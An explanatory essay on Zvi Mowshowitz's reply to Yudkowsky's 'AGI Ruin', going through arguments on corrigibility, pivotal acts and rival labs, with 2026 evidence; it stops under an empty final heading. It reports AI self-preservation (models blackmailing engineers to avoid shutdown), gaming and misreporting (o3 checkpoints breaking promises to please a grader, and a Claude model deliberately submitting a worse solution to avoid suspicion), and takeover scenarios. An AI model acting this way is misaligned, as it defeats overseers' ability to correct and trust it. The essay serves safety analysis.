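# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"

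## The list, the reply and the ideas both assume

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality and, increasingly, the risks of artificial intelligence. In 43 numbered items (the list), he explained why he expected artificial general intelligence to kill everyone on Earth. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, or more. Eight days later, Zvi Mowshowitz published *On AGI Ruin* (the reply), in which he responded to each item in order and mostly agreed.

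### The two authors

In June 2022 Yudkowsky was 42 and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit he had founded. He had left school in the eighth grade, taught himself, and started LessWrong in 2009. He wrote in the list that he had been working on the danger from AGI for twenty-one years.

Mowshowitz had a mathematics degree from Columbia. He had played the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally and was in its Hall of Fame. He had also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and run MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. He wrote a blog, but he didn't start the weekly series on AI that many readers now know him for until February 2023.

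Mowshowitz opened the reply by warning that he did not work in AI safety, lacked technical knowledge of the field, and was going to be wrong in many ways. He had planned not to write it, for fear of making stupid errors and wasting everyone's time. Then anonymous sponsors paid him for his hours, which he also took as evidence that his response was probably worth having. He did not disclose the sum, and nothing in the reply suggests that the sponsors asked for a particular verdict. When he answers a technical item with "Yes, obviously", he is agreeing as a well-read outsider, so his agreement carries less weight than an independent check would.

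The reply appeared on 13 June 2022 under two titles, *On A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong and *On AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on Substack. LessWrong estimates a reading time of 54 minutes for the reply and 30 for the list, but much of the reply is quotation from the list. Members of the site vote on posts, and votes from established members count for more. In a count taken in December 2023 or later, the list had 704 comments and 921 points, the most points of any post from June 2022. The reply had 50 comments and 165 points, which ranked it sixteenth. By 26 August 2026 it had 168 points.

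### How Yudkowsky laid out the list

Yudkowsky did not think the list was well made. He had tried several times to write an orderly case and failed. He says this was because readers have different ideas of why AGI would be survivable. Each wants the point that seems obvious to them addressed first, and some are "loudly upset" if it comes later. So he published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which seemed to him "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing. He uses "dignity" to mean improving humanity's chances of surviving AGI, even slightly, though he expects humanity not to survive.

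Yudkowsky's list has an underlying plan, but it is ordered more like a quarrel than a proof. Sections B and C each open with a sarcastic paraphrase of an optimist, and some claims repeat. The claim that a weak and safe AI could not save the world appears in different settings in #7, #11 and #30.

| Part | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries | −3 to −1 | What readers should already know, what "alignment" means, and why the problem is not impossible in principle |
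| Section A | #1 to #9 | Why someone must solve the problem at full strength, soon, and without a failed attempt |
| Section B.1 | #10 to #15 | Why good behaviour in safe training may not carry over to dangerous conditions |
| Section B.2 | #16 to #24 | Why training a system on a score does not give it the goal its makers had in mind |
| Section B.3 | #25 to #33 | Why looking inside a system, or checking its output, will not settle whether it is safe |
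| Section B.4 | #34 to #36 | Why neither playing AIs off against each other nor locking one up will work |
| Section C | #37 to #43 | Why the people working on AI safety are not on course to fix any of this |

Section B is the technical core. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a *loss function*, a formula that scores its outputs. Yudkowsky argues in B.2 that a good score is evidence about how the system behaves during training but little evidence about what it has come to want. His one worked example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people only on how many descendants they left, and people who became clever enough invented contraception. B.3 concerns *interpretability*, research that tries to work out what a neural network is computing from those internal numbers. He thought the field was far from answering the question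 that matters, whether a system is planning to kill its makers. He added in #26 that even with a clear answer, a laboratory would only know which system not to run.

In Section C, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it occurred, because most of its members chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He added that nobody had a plan, and that a civilisation likely to survive would have written one decades earlier.

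Yudkowsky conceded in item −1 that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea came from neural networks. To train a network, a program passes an error signal backwards through its layers. For decades most networks used the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that multiplies the signal by at most 1/4 at each layer, so that after ten layers no more than about a millionth is left (ignoring the weights of the connections). The later *ReLU*, which is just max(x, 0), passes on the whole signal wherever x is positive. It is simpler than the sigmoid and works better, yet researchers took decades to find and adopt it. He argued that with AGI, they would be working with the equivalent of sigmoids on the one occasion that mattered.

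### What both posts take for granted

*Orthogonality* is the thesis that how capable a mind is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently. In #35 Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that is good enough to inspect designs for molecular machinery but whose only real aim is to have more paperclips. Getting better at engineering would not change that aim. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky argues separately, in B.2, about which goals a particular training method will tend to produce.

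*Instrumental convergence* is the observation that very different goals call for much the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and stopping others from interfering. The example in #23 is an agent sent to fetch coffee: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Even an agent that cares only about the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Together, the two ideas imply that a very capable system with almost any goal that leaves people out has a reason to get rid of them, since they might shut it down or build it a rival.

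Neither author argues for these two ideas. Yudkowsky told readers who did not already see why both were true to look for a different introduction, and Mowshowitz simply said in one sentence that they are. Someone who rejects either idea will find little in the two posts to change their mind, and has to read everything that follows as conditional on both being true.

Instrumental convergence makes it hard to achieve *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. MIRI's researchers looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, and Yudkowsky reports that they failed. An agent that values being shut down too little will resist, and one that values it too much will provoke its operators into shutting it down.

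The other route he considers is to give an AI goals so good that nobody would need to correct it. His candidate is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In #24 he calls both routes unworkable. He argues that CEV is too complicated to teach correctly at the first attempt, and that corrigibility, though simpler, conflicts with the general reasoning that makes a system useful. He compares training for corrigibility to training a machine that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The machine might learn to give that answer on the training problems, but he would expect it to go back to correct arithmetic on new ones.

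The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone. People can learn from earlier mistakes, but a fatal mistake on this try would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky lists several ways a system could become this dangerous. It might be clever enough to build molecular machines and have permission to do so, or it might lack permission but be able to get onto the internet and pay someone to mix the ingredients. It might also break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He attributes nearly all of the danger to having to succeed on this first try. If people could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed the world, he says, they would work out within a century which bright ideas were sound.

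A *pivotal act* is an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's standard example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning to destroy the world's stock of the graphics processors on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate it. Molecular machines would have to track down every chip in a complicated open world, and a system that could do this would be needlessly hard to make safe. He chose the example as a slight overestimate of the power required, because he thought every real pivotal act he knew of was too far outside what people will discuss in public to name. He then uses it to test other people's proposals by asking whether a method could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. Usually, he says, either the system turns out too weak for the job or the method stops working on a system that strong.

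A *pivotal weak act* would be a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Yudkowsky claims in #7 that none exist. One example of what he considers inadequate is using GPT-4, then unreleased, to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter.

The last idea is *alignment* itself, for which Yudkowsky sets a very low bar. He will accept an AGI that can carry out one pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety, or for a machine that shares human values exactly or settles moral dilemmas. By that standard, an AGI that stopped every rival project and killed half a billion people along the way would count as aligned. A few lines later he lowers the bar further, saying that if there are any survivors, the problem is solved. He connects the two standards by claiming, without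 argument, that almost all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain, and that anyone who managed this could probably bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. Mowshowitz adopted the billion-person standard and did not question this claim.

### The core argument

With these terms in hand, the case in the list comes down to a short chain.

"AGI Ruin" starts from the claim that AGI will not stop at the human level. AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games (#1). A system that far ahead of people would need only limited means of acting on the world to overpower them (#2). Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which form a tiny factory for building deadlier machines. He offers this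 as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so an objection to the biochemistry does not by itself refute the claim. He concludes that a failed first attempt to align such a system would be fatal, leaving no chance to try again (#3).

Time is also short. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will have the same ability, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms (#4). If all the leading groups held back, they would only delay the danger, because the computing power needed would keep falling within reach of smaller groups. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and software would remove the deadline.

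The rest of the argument is meant to rule out the natural response, which is to build something weaker. A weak system cannot save anyone because it cannot perform a pivotal act, and the next group will build the strong one anyway. Yudkowsky remarks in #5 that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky also argues that testing a weak system is no substitute for testing a strong one. Developers can only train and correct a system while its errors are survivable, so whatever makes it safe has to keep working in conditions it has never encountered (#10). Some problems will not appear in time. His example in #13 is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. If, for lack of better information, we assume that this problem appears about midway through the problems of superintelligence,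 then about half of them will first appear after systems have begun to hide such things. He presents the figure as a guess, but his reasoning does not depend on the exact fraction.

The remaining task, which Yudkowsky thinks people won't manage, is to align a system strong enough to kill everyone, on the first attempt and before a rival gets there, using methods that nobody has been able to test on anything comparable. He says the combination of time pressure and having only one try makes the problem so bad. Either constraint alone would still be a terrible challenge by historical standards, but he thinks ordinary science would succeed with a century and unlimited retries.

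The argument can therefore fail in more than one place. A pivotal weak act, if someone found one, would remove the need to run a dangerous system immediately. A leader many years ahead of its rivals would still have only one try but could prepare for it far longer. As Mowshowitz noticed, the only interval that matters to the argument is the one between the first group that can build a world-destroying AGI and the groups behind it, and the date AGI arrives hardly matters. When he condensed the list to ten claims and graded each, he found the claim that rests on this interval the least convincing.

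## What Mowshowitz accepted, and his doubt about the deadline

Mowshowitz put his verdict at the top of the reply because he thought many people would reasonably stop before the end. He began by restating the list as ten claims, M1 to M10, in his own order. Yudkowsky never states M7 outright, but Mowshowitz added it because he thought it followed from the rest and was "centrally important".

### The ten claims and his grades

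| | Claim | His grade |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, with no second chance | Full agreement |
| M2 | Every known pivotal act needs a powerful AGI | Mostly agrees, but hopes for an undiscovered path |
| M3 | Unless a pivotal act stops it, AGI arrives roughly on schedule, and five more groups can build it within two years of the first | Least convinced |
| M4 | Safety methods that work on weak AGIs fail on powerful ones | Full agreement |
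| M5 | Most safety ideas and most safety work do nothing to make a powerful AGI safe | Full agreement |
| M6 | Nobody has a plan, and only Yudkowsky seems to understand the problems well enough to explain them | Mostly agrees, but thinks there may be valuable others |
| M7 | Most attempts at AI safety turn into work on capabilities, and the whole effort has so far done net harm | Full agreement |
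| M8 | Nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, and any method of finding out would break down once developers trained on it | Mostly agrees, but feels unable to judge future research |
| M9 | People could solve the problem with enough time and survivable failures, and they have neither | Full agreement |
| M10 | Therefore, doom | Follows from M1 to M9 |

"Full agreement" here means agreement "for all practical purposes".

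If M10 follows from the other nine, doubting M3 weakens it, but less than one might expect, because M3 is only about time. A leading group with a ten-year head start could prepare for much longer, but a failed attempt would still kill everyone (M1), and the group's experience with weak systems would still be a poor guide to strong ones (M4). Mowshowitz also thought that an aligned AGI takes more work than an unaligned one, probably much more. And nobody would know the length of the head start in advance. If the group waited, it would constantly risk having misjudged its rivals, and some of its own people would press it to go ahead.

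Mowshowitz wrote that the probability of doom would still be highly unacceptable even if all his "optimistic doubts" were right, though he gave no number. He added that the doubts mostly don't change what people need to do, or give them any idea how to do it.

### Why would five rivals follow within two years?

Mowshowitz answered the first three items with some version of "Yes, obviously", but wrote of #4, "This is NOT obvious to me." He asked what else would have to be true, besides plentiful GPUs and published algorithms, for five more groups to become capable of destroying the world within two years of the first.

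One requirement is that either no deep insight remains between present methods and AGI, or several groups will have the insight one after another, or it will leak quickly in a form that others can use. Mowshowitz saw no reason to be confident of this, and he connected it to his doubt about #22, the claim that general intelligence has a simple core. He wasn't even sure that better algorithms and more GPUs would be enough to produce AGI.

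The forecast also holds only if the sixth-best group is nearly as able as the best. Mowshowitz could easily imagine a lasting gap in tacit knowledge, team skill, money or willingness to work at the necessary scale.

Mowshowitz also inferred from Yudkowsky's other writings that much of the argument depends on someone stealing the leader's code and removing its safeguards. He agreed that the leader would need real security and might find it unrealistically expensive. But he noted that the thieves would have to know what to steal and then get it to work, and he was "done assuming such competencies will exist at all".

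Mowshowitz granted that rival groups have often reached the same result at nearly the same time. Several had just learned to generate images from text at about the same time, and start-ups and scientists often race each other closely. He thought this was most likely with incremental abilities, where who gets there first mostly depends on who felt like spending money on the problem that year. But he also pointed to discoveries that nobody made for years although anyone could have, and to jobs that people kept doing badly for a very long time. Some inventors, he added, try to tell everyone about an innovation, but nobody listens or works it out independently.

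Mowshowitz named no examples, but *AGI Ruin* contains one, the slow adoption of the ReLU. This example shows only that a good idea can go unused for decades. A long lead also requires one group to find such an idea and keep it from everyone else.

### How fast rivals have caught up

The evidence from released models favours Yudkowsky, and two years looks generous. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Claude model.

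*Open-weight* models matter even more to #4, because their developers publish the trained weights and anyone can download and alter them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days these models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap was somewhat wider on cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

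Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). The length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, though few trends in this field have held steady for that long.

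If we take Anthropic as the leader, five other groups were within about seven months of it on at least one of these measures, which is well under two years. They were OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the makers of Kimi and GLM.

However, benchmark scores can make a follower look closer than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. The open model DeepSeek R1 attracted much attention in January 2025, but they say nobody used it for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

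All these figures measure how quickly rivals catch up with today's models, whereas #4 is about catching up with a system that can destroy the world. Nobody has built such a system, so the two-year forecast is untested, and there are reasons to expect the two cases to differ.

Most importantly, the leader might not release such a system. Mowshowitz worked through a hypothetical version of this in *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In his scenario, Chinese developers are seven months behind, and much of their progress comes from imitating public releases. If OpenAI and Anthropic held every model back for six months, the followers would still be about as far behind the releases, and so roughly a year behind what the leaders were using privately. Meanwhile, the leaders would be using the better models for research, so their lead would compound.

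That mechanism is now plausible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At twice the historical rate, a company seven months behind the leader lacks progress that would previously have taken fourteen months.

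The leaders also don't publish everything they learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that its rivals don't. But these may not include the decisive insight that Mowshowitz imagined, since a company would want to keep even small tricks to itself.

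Unpublished methods could support either side of the argument. A group with much better algorithms could gain a large lead that outsiders would not notice by counting its chips. But once the algorithms spread, groups with much less hardware could follow, as #4 describes.

Mowshowitz conceded in 2022 that incremental abilities tend to arrive in several places at about the same time. Events since then support that concession but barely affect his doubt about the deadline, because it concerned a group that finds something decisive and keeps quiet about it.

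### Can the leaders decide not to build it?

Yudkowsky claimed that if the powerful groups all held back, they would only delay the deadline. In 2022 he complained that the heads of some large laboratories "vocally disdain" talk of safety. In July 2026, by contrast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development.

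OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so the limit would also need other measurements.

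In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that each company can use to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how companies use their computing power. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

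This is close to the prediction in #4. The companies can apparently agree that slowing down would be good, yet even a detailed plan for doing so gains only a year. Mowshowitz warned in the podcast that delaying public releases might not slow frontier development at all. He thought that slowing it would require restricting training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

### Could something weaker save the world?

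Part of Mowshowitz's answer to #7 is that a worldwide halt enforced by governments would be a pivotal act, and nobody would need an AGI to carry it out. Yudkowsky states flatly in #7 that no pivotal weak act exists. He argues that people who can't solve the problem today are up against others of roughly equal ability, so they would need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out themselves, and such an AI is no longer safe merely because it is weak. In #11, he adds that people have looked hard for an exception.

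Mowshowitz replied that people can think dangerous thoughts themselves, since "our cognition is not exactly safe", and might carry out a pivotal act without an AGI's help. He also suspected that some pivotal acts are much easier than burning all the GPUs. He did not explain how such people would overcome opponents of equal ability, which is the obstacle Yudkowsky raises in #7.

Mowshowitz's point about the search is better. If, say, a hundred people look for something independently and each has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.6%, so their failure would be strong evidence that it isn't there. But if they all have the same blind spot, their failure may be little stronger as evidence than one person's. The people who have looked for pivotal weak acts read much the same essays and talk to one another, so Yudkowsky's "not for want of people looking" is weaker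 evidence than it seems.

Mowshowitz also said that if he had an idea he thought would work, he would not write about it. Yudkowsky, who would not name his own candidates either, presumably understands this reticence. But nobody else can check the argument, because we should expect public silence whether no pivotal weak act exists or one exists and its discoverers are discreet. The silence is therefore not evidence for or against Mowshowitz's position. He admitted that no publicly known act would work, and he made a similar reply to #30, about AI outputs that people could check before using.

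### The people working on the problem

Section C of the list turns from machines to researchers, and here Mowshowitz is in one respect harsher than Yudkowsky. In #38, Yudkowsky says that the AI safety field is producing almost nothing of use. Mowshowitz thought this left "the quiet part" unsaid, which was that the field was making matters worse. As he saw it, most safety funding had in effect paid for capabilities research, which brought AGI closer while letting people feel that someone was dealing with the danger. If this claim (M7) is true, recruiting more safety researchers is probably a mistake, unless they grasp the real problem or work on slowing AGI down.

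The reply doesn't weigh harms against benefits to support this. The later forum post *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. That supports half of M7. To show net harm, someone would also have to estimate what the safety work achieved and how much sooner it will bring AGI.

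Mowshowitz later became much more hopeful about new safety work. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview recorded in February 2024, he said there was "lots of meaningful alignment work to be done", and that even showing an approach to be a dead end was useful. He approved of taking a safety job at an AI laboratory, provided the work would not end up improving capabilities, which is a milder form of the worry in M7. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applicants when he advised a charitable fund in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and more in 2025, and he recommended many groups that do alignment research. M7 was a verdict on the whole field up to 2022, so these later statements do not retract it, but he would hardly have recommended those groups if he still believed that most new safety work did harm.

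In point 37, Yudkowsky described bright-eyed young scientists who take on a hard problem, fail, and become cynical old veterans. He argued that the first serious failure with AGI would kill everyone, so newcomers should become cynical at once. Mowshowitz agreed that they should reason their way to a proper respect for the difficulty, but he wanted them to stay bright-eyed. In his experience, veterans mostly don't solve such problems and instead tell young people why their ideas won't work, sometimes when the ideas are right. He also said that many problems turn out to be "shockingly easy" once somebody makes a real attempt.

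He then gave the best argument against his own position. As a veteran *Magic* player, he had been much better at getting things right the first time but worse at innovating. That tradeoff might be worth making for a problem that allows only one try. A newcomer who wrongly believes they have solved alignment may also be willing to switch on an AGI.

Yudkowsky wrote in #39 that he didn't know how to teach people to notice lethal difficulties unprompted. He linked this ability to *security mindset*, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or an attacker could break it. Mowshowitz thought this should be fairly easy to teach, at least compared with alignment. He said he once had no security mindset and had picked some up from Yudkowsky's examples over the years. One self-reported success is weak evidence, but he was surely right that few people had seriously tried to teach it. He suggested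 asking people who work in security.

He was also unpersuaded by #41, where Yudkowsky takes the absence of any other such list as a sign that almost nobody else could write one. Mowshowitz pointed out that very few people in AI safety write well enough, and that anyone else who wrote with so much contempt would get a worse reception.

#40 warns that paying $5 million apiece to proven geniuses from other fields is unlikely to produce great alignment work. Mowshowitz agreed about the likely results but saw another possible benefit. The same $5 million could pay 25 ordinary researchers $200,000 each, and if M7 is right, that might be worse than doing nothing. One genius, chosen for understanding how hard the problem is, would probably fail too, but might at least do no harm. The danger is that very clever people who start thinking about AGI may discover how to build it. He called this the real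 crux and said he didn't know which side was right.

In the last two items, Yudkowsky says that surviving worlds have a written plan decades in advance. Mowshowitz accepted that ours has no plan and wished that it had one. He doubted that surviving worlds do it that way, because almost nobody has a plan for anything in which Yudkowsky could not find gaping holes, and people have got by regardless. Ten years earlier, he wrote, much of what he now knew about ordinary human incompetence would have convinced him that civilisation could not last. He conceded that this is little comfort, since people usually get by through trial and error, which the first critical try does not allow. Still, Yudkowsky assumes in #42 that such a plan could have existed, but he has only this one world to go on and gives no reason to think so.

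## His doubts about the technical claims

Mowshowitz agreed with most of Section B, the technical core of the list. When he doubted a claim, it was usually because he thought that something Yudkowsky treats as hopeless might only be extremely hard. He rarely had a solution, and one or two of his doubts, if correct, would make the outlook worse.

### Deception, and the problems nobody can foresee

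Yudkowsky argued in #13 that some problems won't appear in systems weak enough to study safely. His example was an AI that deceives its makers by behaving well. Mowshowitz accepted that such problems exist but thought the example was a poor one. "Have… you met humans?" he wrote, and brought up dogs and cats. Because he considered deception "not an especially 'advanced' trick", he expected that researchers could easily make it appear early, in a system too weak to do harm.

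He was right about that. In 2025 Anthropic put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas, where some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested what a model's honesty depends on. They used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each a little further on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores answers during training) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task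 that it could finish only with a restricted tool, but first had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's honesty mostly depended on what it believed would score well, though nobody had set out to train it that way. The comparison rests on two checkpoints and on beliefs that the researchers planted. But the paper also cites Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

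Yudkowsky had allowed for experiments like these in #13, where he says that causing problems early would help if researchers could predict all the ones that matter, produce them all in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still work outside it. Mowshowitz claimed only that he could produce deception, and said he didn't know how to solve it. He was as gloomy as Yudkowsky about problems that show up neither in weak AIs nor in people. Nobody can think of these problems, so nobody can prepare for them individually. Either someone finds a general solution, or we have to hope that no such problems exist. More experiments on deception can't rule them out, because an experimenter has to think of a problem before building a test for it.

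His point about pets also makes Yudkowsky's estimate more worrying. If deception appears a fifth of the way through the problems of superintelligence, rather than midway, as Yudkowsky guessed, four fifths of those problems will emerge in systems that may already be hiding things. But systems that deceive early are clumsy enough to catch. Mowshowitz made this argument in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 post, where he called it "great news" that such problems had arrived so soon, because people could now study them.

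### Would pleasing the raters be good enough?

Developers often train an AI on people's ratings of its answers. Yudkowsky objects in #20 that raters make predictable errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings also learns their errors. He says that an AI that perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the raters.

Mowshowitz thought the last step was a leap. He imagined an AI that wants people to like its output and so tells them what they will be happy to hear, even when the results would be quite bad. He noted that politicians do this too, and thought people would often survive errors of this size. He thought that he or Yudkowsky, with such an AI, would be "a favorite" to carry out a pivotal act without killing a billion people. He said this applied only if the AI fit a realistic team's judgments of single answers and nobody had trained it to plan ahead for better ratings later.

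Under those conditions, Mowshowitz is answering a different claim from the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky's lethal system pursues the reward itself and could get more of it by taking control of the raters, whereas Mowshowitz's system has only absorbed the raters' tastes. The second half of the study by Højmark and colleagues bears on which of the two training would produce.

In this half, the planted beliefs concerned trivial points of coding style. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while users (or OpenAI's leaders) prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the second copy's rate. Rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points, and a model that followed its users' preference would have a negative gap. Averaged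 over 14 coding evaluations, the gap tended to grow as o3's training went on. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. In another test, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

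This looks more like Yudkowsky's system than Mowshowitz's, because the model keeps track of the grader and adjusts its behaviour to it. It may also be hard to train away, since a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that aims to do the job, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The evidence is limited because these checkpoints had no safety training and the graders were automated. The measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and Mowshowitz's condition about the long game depends on that difference.

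Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, which is roughly the kind of AI Mowshowitz considers tolerable. It argues that similar motives are at least comparably plausible and bring different risks. A second proposal from the same group, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, is closer to his view. It tentatively suggests that developers steer any cheating that training encourages into a controlled, harmless kind of reward-seeking. If that worked, the result might resemble the AI Mowshowitz thought he could use, but developers would have to build it deliberately.

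### Checking a proof and checking a plan

An AGI's motives matter more if people can't check everything it proposes, and Yudkowsky argues that they can't. He says the AGI searches options that people don't (#28), its outputs act through a world that people only partly understand (#29), and no output that a person could check would be enough to save the world (#30).

Mowshowitz agreed that people can't review every option an AGI considers, but he wasn't sure it was impossible to foresee what its chosen output would do, which may be much easier. He imagined an AI that is far better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, but occasionally cheats on a step in a proof. Tao could never have found the proofs himself, but he could still read them and correctly identify the ones where the AI cheated.

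Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, nobody could factor the product of two 100-digit primes by hand, but anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them.

Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody then needs Tao to check the proof, and people only have to confirm that the theorem is stated as they meant it. This also eases Mowshowitz's own worry that a much smarter AGI could manipulate anyone who reads its output.

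None of this refutes #30. That would take a single output that is both checkable and powerful enough to be pivotal, and a theorem is checkable but not pivotal. A proof's validity depends only on its definitions, axioms and steps, all of which people can inspect. A plan to stop every rival AGI project depends on chemistry, computer security and how governments react, and nothing like Lean exists for checking those. Mowshowitz himself named nanotechnology and protein folding as areas where checking probably fails, and he said that people can't learn anything about the outputs they can't check from the ones they can.

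The mathematics does undermine one of Yudkowsky's supporting reasons. He says in #30 that an AI whose plan you can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain. But a pair of factors of a large number is easy to understand and check, however hard it was to find. He could reply that a pair of numbers isn't a plan of action, but his argument would then depend on the difference between mathematics and the world, and very little on the AI's strength.

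### Is there a simple core of alignment?

In item #21, Yudkowsky gives what he calls his central result, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they make its predictions fail, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that happens to score well in training. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known small example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If they moved the coin, the agent could still run well but would run to the wrong place.

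Mowshowitz thought the conclusion was probably right, but the steps leading to it didn't convince him. He argued that training corrects a false belief only if the belief causes mistakes on the training data and those mistakes affect the score, and many false beliefs do neither. In his version of the argument, training for a goal tends to fix on a proxy for it. That proxy may fail badly outside training and stay fixed while abilities keep adjusting and improving.

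In #22 Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why one optimisation process could stumble on it, and that alignment has no such core. His evidence is again evolution, which never gave people the explicit aim of leaving descendants. Mowshowitz answered "Probably, but seems overconfident." He asked when an explicit goal of having descendants would have started to work better than the alternatives. An animal that can't work out which actions lead to more grandchildren gains nothing from wanting them, and does better with hunger and lust. Perhaps only people could have used such a goal, and only since industrial civilisation. If so, natural selection has had very few generations to find it. Before then, he suggested, hard-wiring the goal might even have been a handicap.

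This is a good objection, because evolution's failure to find a core of alignment is weak evidence against one if evolution had hardly begun to select for it. But the same reasoning applies to AI training, as he partly recognized. Today's systems also gain little from the kind of alignment a much stronger system would need, so training them won't produce it by default. If a simple core exists, people will have to find it deliberately, and he thought it better for any plan not to count on that.

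### Officials who step down

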